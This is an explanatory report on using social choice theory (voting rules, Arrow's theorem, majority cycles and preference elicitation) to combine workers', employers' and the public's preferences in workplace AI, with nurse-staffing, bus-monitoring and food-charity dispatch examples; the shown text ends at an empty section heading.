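# Combining the Preferences of Workers, Employers and the Public in the Design of Workplace AI

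## Preferences, voting rules and the people affected by workplace AI

Many employers now use AI systems to schedule shifts, assign tasks or monitor staff. The stakeholders in such a system, meaning the people or groups it affects, are mainly the workers, the employer and the public that the organisation serves. They often want different things from the system, but they must all share one design. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. It developed around elections and committees, and researchers have more recently begun to apply it to AI.

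A hospital might use a tool to allocate nurses to wards. Every morning, the tool would forecast how many patients each ward will have, compare the forecast with the roster, and move nurses from wards with staff to spare to wards that are short. Hospitals already run similar software. HCA Healthcare, an American hospital chain, has a staffing platform named Timpani in nearly 80 hospitals. According to the American Medical Association's *How HCA Healthcare uses scale to improve patient care*, Timpani considers expected patient demand, staff skills and individual scheduling preferences.

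For nurses, the design determines where they work and how much notice they get. *Stretching Boundaries* (Fischer, Leeftink and Lenferink, 2025) reports interviews with 27 nurses at five Dutch hospitals about float pools, groups of nurses who move between units as needed. Ten of them already floated between wards and mostly liked it for the variety and what they learned. (Nurses who hated floating may have left the pool before the interviews.) The other 17, intensive-care nurses whose hospitals planned to share staff, expected a heavier burden and wanted rewards in return. The evidence that short notice puts nurses off is clearer. IU Health, the largest hospital system in Indiana, at first decided at around 5 a.m. each day which nurses to send to another hospital that day, and hardly any took part (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Dynamic Redeployment of Nurses Across Hospitals*, 2025). It now drafts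 the moves two weeks ahead and corrects them each morning.

Management stands to save money from nurse staffing tools. Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing a prediction driven framework for emergency department nurse staffing*, estimate that one tool saves $162 an hour, or about $1.4 million a year for a single emergency department. Patients there waited slightly longer while the tool was in use, about 33 minutes on average compared with 29 before, but without a comparison hospital the study cannot establish whether the tool caused the difference. Patients can suffer much greater harm if a tool leaves a ward short of nurses. *Nursing Team Composition and Mortality Following Acute Hospital Admission* links days of low nurse staffing to a substantially higher risk of death, which temporary staff do not fully offset.

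### Where the choices arise

How these gains and losses are distributed depends on decisions made while building the tool. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify each stage in the development of a machine-learning system at which stakeholders could have a say, and match most stages to a problem that social choice theorists have already studied. The middle column below applies their analysis to the nurse tool.

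| Stage | A choice in the nurse tool | Related problem in social choice theory |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether to build it, and what it must achieve before anyone may use it | Electing a small set of metrics; taking the median of proposed thresholds |
| Data | Which wards and years the forecast learns from; whether sick-leave records are off limits | Dividing a dataset among types of data to fit people's preferred shares |
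| Labels | Which past shifts count as "understaffed" | Voting among annotators, or keeping the spread of their answers |
| Architecture | Whether to accept a less accurate model that can explain a move | A vote among the models that can do the job, or a right of veto |
| Objective | How much money one missing nurse is worth | A vote among candidate objectives |
| Fine-tuning | Which principles guide a chatbot that answers nurses' queries | Combining pairwise judgements; electing a set of principles |
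| Deployment | Whether the finished tool has met the thresholds | An explicit collective decision |
| Behaviour in use | What the tool does when two principles clash on a busy morning | Agreeing general principles in advance, since nobody can hold a vote at 5 a.m. |

The authorisation row shows how much the method of combining answers can matter, even when each answer is a single number. Suppose five people each propose the longest average wait at which the hospital may keep the tool, and their answers are 20, 25, 30, 35 and 90 minutes. The mean is 40 and the median is 30. If the last person exaggerates and writes 900, the mean rises to 202 but the median stays at 30. Bachmann and colleagues recommend median-based procedures for this reason.

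In the objective row, a preference can disappear into a constant. The model that Liu and colleagues built for moving nurses between hospitals minimises one total:

*cost = pay and travel for planned moves + pay and travel for same-day moves + cancellation fees + 15 × nurses missing*

Costs are measured in multiples of the daily premium a nurse earns for working away from home. The researchers themselves set the penalty for an empty post at 15, so that the model would always order a same-day move rather than leave it unfilled. In their base scenario, the most expensive same-day move costs 4.9 (two days at 1.6 times the premium, plus 1.7 for travel), so any penalty above 4.9 would have had the same effect for a one-day gap. A higher penalty favours patients and makes more nurses travel. The formula counts a nurse's dislike of a move only through the money the move costs.

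Few of the people affected currently help make choices like these. Bachmann and colleagues describe consequential design decisions as the work of a small number of people at the centre. Park and Newbold (2026), in *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, observe that hospitals usually buy their AI and file the purchase under information technology rather than staffing. They urge nurse leaders to keep a register of what each system optimises and who approved it. ASTP, the US government's office for health technology policy, found that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, and Healthcare Dive reports from its figures that committees and department heads are most often responsible for evaluating the tools. But checking a finished tool for accuracy or bias gives them much less power than setting its objective would.

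Workers' own accounts fit this picture, though the evidence is thin. In a survey by Organise, a campaign group, 51.5% of respondents said they had no say over AI at work and learned of decisions afterwards. Judging by the percentages, only about a hundred people responded.

### Asking people what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers. A hospital could ask its nurses to rank the wards from best to worst, to rate each ward from 0 to 10, or to divide 100 points among them. It could also use pairwise comparisons, in which nurses choose the better of two options.

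Rankings and pairwise comparisons show the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Suppose two nurses both prefer the surgical ward to the children's ward. One rates them 10 and 9, and the other rates them 10 and 1 because shifts on the children's ward start before her child's school opens. Their rankings are identical, so a tool that uses only rankings has no basis for keeping the second nurse off the children's ward rather than the first.

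Ratings and points show how strong a preference is, but comparing them between people is difficult. Economists use the word utility for a number that measures how good an outcome is for one person. A welfare function is a formula that scores an outcome from the utilities of everyone affected, and the simplest one adds them up. With addition, the second nurse's loss of 9 points outweighs a gain of 1 point for each of eight colleagues. That is fair only if her points mean the same as theirs. Judging whether one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's loss is called an interpersonal comparison. The ratings alone cannot justify such a judgement, because each nurse fills in the scale in her own way.

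An employer can also infer preferences from what people do instead of asking them, as IU Health in effect did when nurses turned down the early-morning moves. This is risky because people's choices may not reflect their preferences. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes people's instructions, intentions, actual choices and interests, any of which an AI system could be designed to follow. A nurse who accepts every night shift may like nights or may need the money. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, gives habit and fatigue as further reasons why behaviour can be a poor guide.

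### One set of rankings, three winners

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective ranking or choice. To see how much depends on it, suppose that a hospital asks three nurses, two managers and two patient representatives how its tool may move staff. The options and the rankings are invented:

- *Volunteers*: the tool moves only nurses who have volunteered.
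- *Planned*: it fixes all moves two weeks ahead and never changes them.
- *Mixed*: it plans two weeks ahead and can order extra moves on the day, at higher pay.
- *Same-day*: it orders every move that morning, at higher pay.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nurses | Volunteers | Planned | Mixed | Same-day |
| One nurse | Volunteers | Mixed | Same-day | Planned |
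| Two managers | Planned | Mixed | Same-day | Volunteers |
| Two patient representatives | Mixed | Same-day | Planned | Volunteers |

The managers want low and predictable costs, the patient representatives want a tool that can respond to today's patients, and one of the nurses is interested in the higher pay.

**Plurality** counts first places only. Volunteers wins with three, against two each for Planned and Mixed.

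**Pairwise majority** compares each option with every other. Planned beats Volunteers, Mixed and Same-day by 4 votes to 3 each, so it is the Condorcet winner, meaning the option that beats every other. Some sets of rankings have no Condorcet winner, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

**The Borda rule** gives each option points for its place in each ranking. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, a second 2, a third 1 and a fourth none. Mixed wins with 14 points, ahead of Planned with 12, Volunteers with 9 and Same-day with 7.

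Three reasonable-sounding procedures therefore give three different designs from the same ballots. Volunteers has the weakest claim, since it loses all its pairwise contests and four of the seven voters rank it last. The choice between Planned and Mixed is harder. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it receives across all its pairwise contests. Planned wins each of its three contests 4–3, for a score of 12. Mixed receives 4 votes against Volunteers, 3 against Planned and 7 against Same-day, for a score of 14. Pairwise majority counts only whether an option wins each contest, while Borda also counts the margin, so Mixed's 7–0 win over Same-day makes up for its narrow loss to Planned.

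*From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), on software that matches people to jobs, notes a similar split between Condorcet methods, which favour matches with majority support, and Borda, which tends to leave room for more niche objectives. This is at most a tendency, since the Borda winner in the hospital example is the least niche option, the only one that no voter puts last.

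### Judging a rule by axioms

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by stating general conditions, or axioms, that a good rule should meet, and then checking which rules meet them. Single examples are of limited use because a critic can find an awkward one for any rule. Arrow's theorem, covered in the next section, concerns how far one rule can meet such conditions at the same time.

The Pareto condition requires the collective ranking to place one option above another if everyone prefers it. All seven voters put Mixed above Same-day, so a rule that ranked Same-day higher would violate it. Hardly anyone objects to the condition, but it does little to ensure fairness, because an outcome that is ideal for the managers and terrible for everyone else can still satisfy it.

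Independence of irrelevant alternatives is more contentious. It requires that the collective order of two options depend only on how people rank those two. Suppose the five voters who do not already rank Same-day last move it to last and change nothing else. No voter has changed their order of Planned and Mixed, but Planned now has 15 Borda points and Mixed 14, so the winner changes. A defender of Borda can reply that the number of options a voter ranks between two others is a rough sign of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other, and that a voting rule should be allowed to take this into account.

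A rule is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting a preference. Borda is not strategy-proof, because the two managers can gain by ranking their real second choice, Mixed, last. They would report the order Planned, Same-day, Volunteers, Mixed. If one of them does so, Planned ties with Mixed at 12 points. If both do, Planned wins.

Bachmann and colleagues apply this way of judging voting rules to finished AI systems. They write a system as a function, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y. For the nurse tool, X would be the morning's forecast and roster, each P one stakeholder's stated preferences, and Y the allocation. Many current systems don't take any P's as input. Those that do can be tested for participation, the axiom that stating a preference must never leave a person worse off than staying silent. If a nurse says she could tolerate the children's ward and is sent there every week as a result,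 the system violates this axiom. Since machine-learning systems rarely satisfy any axiom perfectly, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting violations over many test cases.

### Who counts, how much, and over what

Axioms apply only after someone has decided who the voters are, how much weight each voter gets and what the options are. These three questions come up in every case in this report.

*Who is counted?* *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists workers, employers, shareholders and customers as stakeholders in workplace language models, and finds that current uses don't match workers' priorities. In practice the list is often shorter. For *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied 56 publications and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that even in projects meant to empower stakeholders,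 the project's owners usually decided who counted as one. If the hospital leaves out its two patient representatives, Volunteers replaces Planned as the Condorcet winner, beating every other option by 3 votes to 2.

A voting weight is how much one person's or group's preference counts in the result. Even with equal weights, the seven seats give nurses more votes than patients, and a stakeholder whom the tool affects more may deserve more influence. If each patient representative's ballot counts double, Mixed wins under all three rules. Bachmann and colleagues want the weights to come from a democratic process, such as a council with expert advisers, but someone would then have to choose the council's members and their voting weights.

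Whoever drafts the list of options can sometimes decide the outcome without changing any ballots. Removing Same-day from the hospital's list makes Planned the Borda winner, with 8 points to 7 for Mixed. The list also lacks an option to have no tool. That omission is common. Public-sector interviewees told Delgado and colleagues that legislation had already mandated the AI system, so stakeholders could discuss only how to use it.

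## Three groups choose a monitoring system: majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the hospital example, the option Planned beat every other option in a majority vote. Some sets of rankings have no such winner, and a smaller invented case shows why. A bus company is considering software that records speeding, harsh braking and lateness. The options are no monitoring (A), team-level monitoring that reports only averages for each group of drivers (B), and individual tracking (C). The workers, the employer and the public each have one vote.

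| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | A (no monitoring) | B (team-level) | C (individual) |
| Employer | C (individual) | A (no monitoring) | B (team-level) |
| Public | B (team-level) | C (individual) | A (no monitoring) |

The workers want as little monitoring as possible. The employer wants to know which drivers to retrain. It can't learn this from team averages, so it would rather save the money if it can't track individuals. The public wants some check on speeding, but fears that drivers under individual tracking will skip stops to stay on time.

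The workers and the employer prefer A to B, so A beats B by 2 votes to 1. The workers and the public prefer B to C, so B beats C. The employer and the public prefer C to A, so C beats A. This is called a majority cycle, and the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described it in 1785. Each group's own ranking is consistent, but whichever option the company adopts, two of the three groups would rather replace it with another. Plurality and the Borda rule both produce a three-way tie, because each option is ranked first by one group, second by another and third by the remaining one.

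### Choosing the winner by choosing the order

A committee might try to settle the matter with two votes, the first between two of the options and the second between the winner and the remaining option.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| A against C | C | C against B | B |

The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes decides the outcome. An employer running this consultation could first hold a vote between team-level monitoring and no monitoring, and then put the winner against individual tracking. Individual tracking, the employer's first choice, would win, and both votes would be honest majority votes. The table assumes that every group votes by its true ranking. If all three groups look ahead and vote tactically, the order still decides the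 outcome, but a different option wins.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporary Borda studied the merits and faults of particular rules. In work he published in 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow started from the axioms instead and asked which rules could meet them all. His answer concerns any finite group of people choosing among at least three options. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets it out, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

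- *Unrestricted rankings*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Collective ranking*: the result always orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never forms a cycle.
- *Pareto condition*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
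- *No dictator*: there is no person whose every strict preference becomes the collective preference, whatever the others want.

Pairwise majority voting fails only the second condition, and Borda fails only independence. An employer is a "dictator" in the technical sense only if the rule would side with it for every possible combination of rankings, so getting its way in several votes does not make it one.

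D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives a proof for three voters that needs only eight cases. The version below leaves out ties.

Suppose the rule puts A above B when only the workers prefer A to B. Let the workers rank A, B, C while the other two groups rank B, C, A. The collective ranking puts A above B by assumption and B above C by the Pareto condition, so it puts A above C. Only the workers prefer A to C here, so by independence the rule puts A above C whenever only the workers prefer it. Repeating the argument with other pairs shows that if the workers win alone on one pair, they win alone on every pair, in both directions. The same reasoning applies to any other group, and to any two groups that outvote the third.

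Three yes-or-no questions therefore describe the whole rule. Do the workers win when they stand alone against the other two? Does the employer? Does the public? That leaves eight possible rules:

| Who can win alone | Number of rules | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | This is majority voting, which cycles on the bus company's rankings |
| One group | 3 | That group is a dictator |
| Two groups | 3 | Some rankings produce a cycle |
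| All three groups | 1 | The bus company's rankings produce the same cycle in reverse |

If only the workers can win alone, they also win with one ally, because the group opposing them is then alone and loses. The workers therefore always win, which makes them a dictator.

A rule that lets the workers and the employer each win alone, but not the public, can produce a cycle. This happens when the workers rank the systems C, A, B, the employer ranks them B, C, A and the public ranks them C, B, A. Only the workers prefer A to B, so A goes above B. Only the employer prefers B to C, so B goes above C. But everyone prefers C to A, so C goes above A, which completes the cycle. Swapping the groups' roles shows that the other two rules of this kind can also produce cycles, which leaves only the three dictatorships.

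Adding options doesn't help, since people may disagree about just three of them. With more voters, there are too many cases to check by hand. D'Antoni counts 128 rules for four voters and 32,768 for five. Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, covers any number of voters with a different argument. Suppose everyone ranks B last, and then one person after another moves B to first. B can never be in the middle of the collective ranking, say below A and above C. If it were, everyone could move C above A without changing how they rank B against either, and the collective ranking would still put A above C, against a unanimous preference. So B jumps from last to first in the collective ranking when some person moves it. Geanakoplos then proves that this person is a dictator.

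Livson and Prokopenko (2025) prove in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* that if a rule meets all the other conditions, some combination of rankings produces a cycle through every available option.

Arrow's theorem implies that some sets of rankings cause problems, but not that all do. Leaving ties aside, three groups can rank three options in 216 ways, and only 12 produce a majority cycle. If the public ranked B, A, C instead of B, C, A, option A (no monitoring) would beat both alternatives. A company that already knew its groups' rankings could look for a rule that handles them, but once the rankings are known, everyone can see which rule favours them. Arrow's reason for requiring a rule to handle every combination of rankings was that people have to choose the rule before they know the preferences.

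### Four ways out

**Preferences along one line.** Options A, B and C lie on a line in order of how closely they monitor drivers. A group's preferences are single-peaked if it has a favourite point on this line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The workers' and the public's preferences are single-peaked, but the employer's are not, because the employer ranks both A and C above B.

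Suppose the employer ranked C, B, A instead. The employer and the public would then prefer B to A, and the workers and the public would still prefer B to C, so B would beat both rivals. With the options placed in the order A, B, C, each group now likes an option less the further it lies from the group's favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences have this pattern and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking without cycles, and the winner is the favourite of the median voter, here the public.

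Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the original rankings are not single-peaked on any ordering of the options along the line. Whichever option is in the middle, one group ranks it last, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle option last.

This solution depends on the preferences people happen to have, so nobody can adopt it just by choosing a rule, although discussion sometimes brings preferences closer to a shared line. The employer's original ranking was reasonable, so it is risky to rely on a rule that works only when nobody holds that ranking. When the number of voters is even, tied votes can again spoil the collective ranking. One remedy is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking, but someone has to choose that ranking.

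**Strength of preference.** In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework from rankings to utilities. Here are some invented ones, consistent with the rankings above:

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Employer | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Public | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 17 |

Adding up the groups' points makes B the winner, without a cycle. But if the employer's points count double, C wins with 27, and if the workers' points count triple, A wins with 33. Sen proved that using utilities is not enough to avoid the impossibility, and that the utilities must also be comparable between people. The company has to decide how much each group's points are worth relative to the others', and in this example that decision can make any of the three systems win.

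*Welfarist Control Design* (2026), which covers systems that serve many people at once, explains that even limited comparisons, such as judging that one person is worse off than another, make more rules possible. If the company can compare how well off the groups are, but not how much each gains or loses, it can still pick the option under which the worst-off group does best. With these numbers, that option is B, because its lowest score is 2 and every other option's lowest score is 0.

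People could also grade the options in words, from "excellent" to "terrible", and the company could choose the option with the best median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. However, everyone must use the words in roughly the same way. If one group uses "poor" to mean what another means by "acceptable", the grades may carry no more information than rankings, in which case a similar impossibility result applies.

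**Dropping independence.** Borda drops independence, although Stanford notes that it still meets a weaker form of it. The drawback, as with the hospital's list, is that it gives power to whoever writes the options. Suppose a vendor offers the individual tracker in two versions, C and a slightly plainer C2, and every group ranks C2 directly below C. Borda now gives C 6 points, B 5, A 4 and C2 3. Individual tracking wins what was a tie, although nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Adding a similar near-copy of A or B instead would make that option win.

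Mapping Ignorance's *Voting theory* (2021) gives this danger as the reason for requiring independence. The danger also arises in AI training. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, under idealised conditions, a standard way of training language models on human comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores. They identify near-duplicate answers as a particular concern.

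Another approach keeps majority voting and relaxes independence only where cycles appear. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) proposes discarding the narrowest win in each cycle. This can settle a large vote in which the margins differ. At the bus company, all three wins are by 2 to 1, so the procedure discards all of them and leaves a three-way tie.

The company could also settle for a partial ranking, placing one option above another only when all three groups agree. This rule never produces a cycle, but it cannot produce a decision at the bus company because the groups do not agree on any pair of options. The company would probably keep whatever it already has, which suits the workers if that is no monitoring and the employer if the trackers are already in the buses.

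The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed how general this problem is. If a rule keeps strict collective preferences consistent, allows ties to be inconsistent and meets Arrow's other requirements, there must be a group of people who decide the outcome whenever they all agree, and each of them can block any strict collective preference that goes against their own. People sometimes want such a veto, and works councils, elected by employees, hold one over some decisions. As a general method, however, it heavily favours whoever likes the status quo.

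### Several trade-offs at once

Black's result requires the options to be arranged along a single line, but workplace systems rarely differ in only one respect. Monitoring systems can differ in how they affect pay, how much they intrude on privacy, and how accurate they are. With just two dimensions, majority cycles can occur.

Suppose the bus company must choose how much data to collect and how much of the resulting savings to pay out to workers, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Each group has an ideal design and prefers designs closer to it. The workers' ideal is (0, 10), meaning no data and the maximum payout. The employer's is (10, 0), and the public's is (5, 5). The public's ideal beats every other design in a majority vote because it lies on the straight line between the other two ideals, so any move towards the workers' ideal takes the design further from the employer's, and vice versa.

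Now shift the public's ideal slightly, to (6, 6):

- (5, 5) beats (6, 6), because it is closer to both the workers' and the employer's ideals.
- (5, 6) beats (5, 5), because it is closer to both the workers' and the public's.
- (6, 6) beats (5, 6), because it is closer to both the employer's and the public's.

That is a cycle, and no design is stable. The three ideals now form a triangle. If a design does not lie on the side joining two groups' ideals, moving it to the nearest point on that side brings it closer to both ideals, so both groups will vote for the change. No design can lie on all three sides at once, so a majority can replace any design.

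The political scientist Charles Plott showed in 1967 that a majority choice in such settings is stable only if, roughly, the voters pair off around it, so that everyone who wants to move the design in one direction is matched by someone who wants the opposite. This requirement remains even with many voters. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, derive the same kind of balance for a continuous spread of voters. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, finds that even modest differences in taste rule out the usual conditions for stability.

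McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when no stable choice exists, the majority cycle generally covers almost the whole space of designs. An agenda-setter can then use a series of majority votes to move the group from almost any design to almost any other, even one that everyone likes less than some alternative.

In practice an agenda-setter probably has less control over the outcome. Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, show that an agenda-setter can move a series of votes towards the centre of opinion much more easily than away from it, and they expect plausible agendas to end up near the middle. An agenda that leads the bus company to a design everyone dislikes would probably need many odd-looking steps, and someone would probably object.

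A company can also restrict the proposals. Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, considers voting on one dimension at a time. In the example, the median ideal is 6 for data and 6 for pay, so separate votes end at (6, 6). The workers and the employer would both prefer (5, 5), but separate votes don't allow them to trade less pay for less data.

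### How often cycles occur

Majority cycles rarely leave a national election without a Condorcet winner. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and converted the ratings into rankings. They found no such case in the 212 parliamentary elections and one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. That cycle disappeared when they corrected the sample for under-represented voters.

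Results from other kinds of vote are more mixed. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) examines ranked-choice elections and online polls. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers varied rankings, including those from Formula 1 seasons and rankings of cities.

| Votes | Share without a Condorcet winner | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 253 national elections | 0.4% | Barbaro and Kurella |
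| 538 American ranked-choice elections | 0.4% | Todd and Volić |
| 1,070 Scottish elections | 1.3% | Todd and Volić |
| 22,309 online polls | 26.4% | Todd and Volić |
| All rankings in the varied collection | 14% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |
| City rankings in that collection | 63% | *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* |

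The larger figures overstate the number of cycles, because an option that ties with a rival also fails to beat it. In the varied collection, 8% of all the rankings and 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none. That leaves 6% and 35% in which every option lost to another, which requires a cycle.

Barbaro and Kurella explain the election results by pointing out that voters' preferences are far from random. Among any three parties, people seldom rank the ideologically middle one last. One party can beat all its rivals even if some voters' preferences aren't single-peaked. This happened in the Dutch election of 2017, when about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three leading parties. Politics in these countries wasn't one-dimensional either. Describing the ratings took three underlying dimensions in 49% of the elections and two in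 another 34%. This doesn't contradict McKelvey, because his result concerns a space in which someone can propose any design at all, whereas voters choose from a short, fixed list.

It is hard to say how far this carries over to workplaces. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* quotes the political scientist Adrian Van Deemen's remark that researchers have studied the paradox mainly in large elections. A company that consults three groups has only three votes, and the groups' preferences may not fit anything like a left–right scale. Cycles seem least likely when the options differ mainly in one respect, such as how closely the system monitors people. They are a greater risk when the parties can keep amending a package of pay, data and accuracy.

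In Barbaro and Kurella's election survey data, 93.4% of Borda winners were also Condorcet winners, so a split like the one in the hospital example is uncommon, at least among national parties. Plurality did worse. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, the candidate with the most votes would have lost to every rival in a two-way contest.

### Does the theorem make stakeholder design impossible?

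*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) draws the sweeping conclusion from Arrow's theorem that no definition of society's best interest can be coherent, fair and non-dictatorial at once, and that trying to optimise collective welfare always leads to contradictions.

This goes too far. Adding up the three groups' utilities is a coherent procedure that has no dictator and gives an answer for any set of numbers. Arrow excluded it by assumption because he thought that comparing one person's utility with another's made no sense. That view would be a good reason for pessimism, but anyone who thinks that a driver's loss of privacy can matter more than a manager's small saving has already rejected it. The paper is more convincing when it adds that optimising collective welfare involves normative choices, such as the bus company's exchange rates between groups.

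Researchers have also built the kind of method that the strong claim rules out. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives procedures that maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group, and applies them to people's real preferences about matters such as kidney allocation. The procedures rely on a substantial assumption, that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the outcome, but this assumption is about how people value things and is unrelated to Arrow's theorem.

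The law has also long expected people to balance conflicting interests. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes the duty of impartiality that binds trustees and company directors. They need not treat all beneficiaries equally, and directors may change the weights they give different shareholders as circumstances change, but neither may let self-interest or favouritism influence the balance. The duty restricts who may set the weights and for what reasons, but it does not supply a formula.

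*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* cites a more careful argument for pessimism by the political theorist Sean Ingham. He argues that Arrow's theorem threatens a populist idea of democratic legitimacy even if majority cycles never happen. A bus company would run into this difficulty if it defended individual tracking as simply "what our stakeholders want". It would be safer for the company to say that it followed a procedure the groups had accepted beforehand, and to explain why it chose that procedure.

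*Artificial Intelligence, Creative Labor, and Social Choice* describes its use of Arrow's theorem as an "analytic analogy" for trade-offs between efficiency and equity. Arrow's conditions refer to neither, and his theorem holds whether or not the two conflict. Such trade-offs may well be unavoidable, but the evidence for them has to come from labour markets and contracts.

Engineers and philosophers have also applied the theorem to choices based on several criteria, with cost, privacy and accuracy taking the place of voters. It applies to these choices only if each of its conditions still makes sense. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that the requirement to handle every combination of rankings does not make sense for moral criteria, because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank the same options in only one way. The same seems true of a technical criterion such as accuracy, since the measured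 error rates of two trackers determine how they rank.

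## A food charity's dispatch algorithm built from stakeholders' votes

The hospital and the bus company each had one design to choose, but a system that assigns work makes a new decision with every job, and its stakeholders can't vote each time. In an approach called virtual democracy, researchers learn each person's preferences in advance, build a model that predicts how that person would rank any set of options, and count the predicted rankings as votes. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of this approach with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes on surplus food.

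### Need against distance

Grocery shops and other donors call the charity when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher employed by the charity decides which organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, should get it and posts the trip on an app, where a volunteer signs up to drive. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient or came to mind, and 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software that would cut the workload and spread the food more fairly.

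The staff found it hard to weigh need against distance, and their uncertainty made them open to asking other people. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers' time but favours clients who need it less. Sending it to poorer areas can mean longer drives, for which staff find it harder to get a driver.

Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 participants: the 3 employees who oversaw the matching, 8 people from recipient organisations, 6 volunteers (counting a couple who volunteered together as one) and 6 people from donor organisations. Apart from the staff, the participants had answered an email from the charity, and all but one were white. Fifteen of the 23 stayed to the end.

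### Turning answers into a model

Each participant began with 40 to 50 pairwise comparisons. For each comparison, a web page showed two imaginary recipient organisations with randomly drawn characteristics, and the participant chose which should get the donation. The characteristics were the travel time, the number of clients, the weeks since the organisation's last donation, its donations over the past three months, and the poverty rate, household income and access to fresh food in its clients' neighbourhood. The page also showed the type of food being donated. The researchers left out the organisation's type and address because participants might have used them to guess the clients' race, age or gender.

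The researchers then fitted a random utility model to each person's answers. Such a model assumes that a person gives every option a score, that a random error shifts each score a little, and that the person picks whichever option comes out higher. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the characteristics:

*score = β₁ × travel time + β₂ × poverty rate + β₃ × weeks since last donation + …*

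*probability of choosing Q over P = Φ(score of Q − score of P)*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50% and a difference of 1 into 84%. The second formula holds when each error has a variance of ½, the value that one of the researchers gives in a lecture, Procaccia (2026), *Social Choice and AI*. Here is an invented volunteer, with each characteristic rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

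| | Travel time (out of 60 minutes) | Poverty rate (out of 60%) | Weeks since last donation (out of 12) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's weights | −2 | 1.5 | 1 | |
| Organisation P | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Organisation Q | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Q is twice as far away, but it serves a much poorer area and has waited longer. Its score is 0.65 higher, so the model predicts that the volunteer would choose Q about 74% of the time. Training looks for the weights that make the person's actual answers most probable. The researchers also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear model predicted best with so few answers and was the easiest to explain.

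These scores measure something different from the utilities in the bus company's table. Participants were asked who should get the food, and Lee and colleagues interpreted their answers as views about what benefits society, not what suits the participants themselves. The two can differ. Staff had assumed that volunteers would prioritize short drives, but in some volunteers' models, recipients' needs had as much weight as travel time.

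In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules by giving points to each characteristic. They later compared their written rule with their learned model, and 10 of the 15 who did this chose the learned model as the one that represented them better. Among the 14 participants with results for both, the learned models matched people's answers to 50 new comparisons 83% of the time on average, and the written rules 78%. Accuracy varied widely between participants. One volunteer's learned model matched only 56% of her answers, little better than chance, while her written rule matched 80%.

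People also stated different preferences depending on how they were asked. One employee's written rule favoured poor areas, but when she compared concrete pairs she thought of daily operations and put more weight on travel time. She chose the model learned from her comparisons because she found it more realistic. The director of a shelter and food pantry kept his written rule, although it matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought a policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions. Accuracy can't settle who was right, because the test used more pairwise comparisons, which favoured the model trained on them. Despite this problem, researchers have since reused the method with shift workers.

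### The vote and its weights

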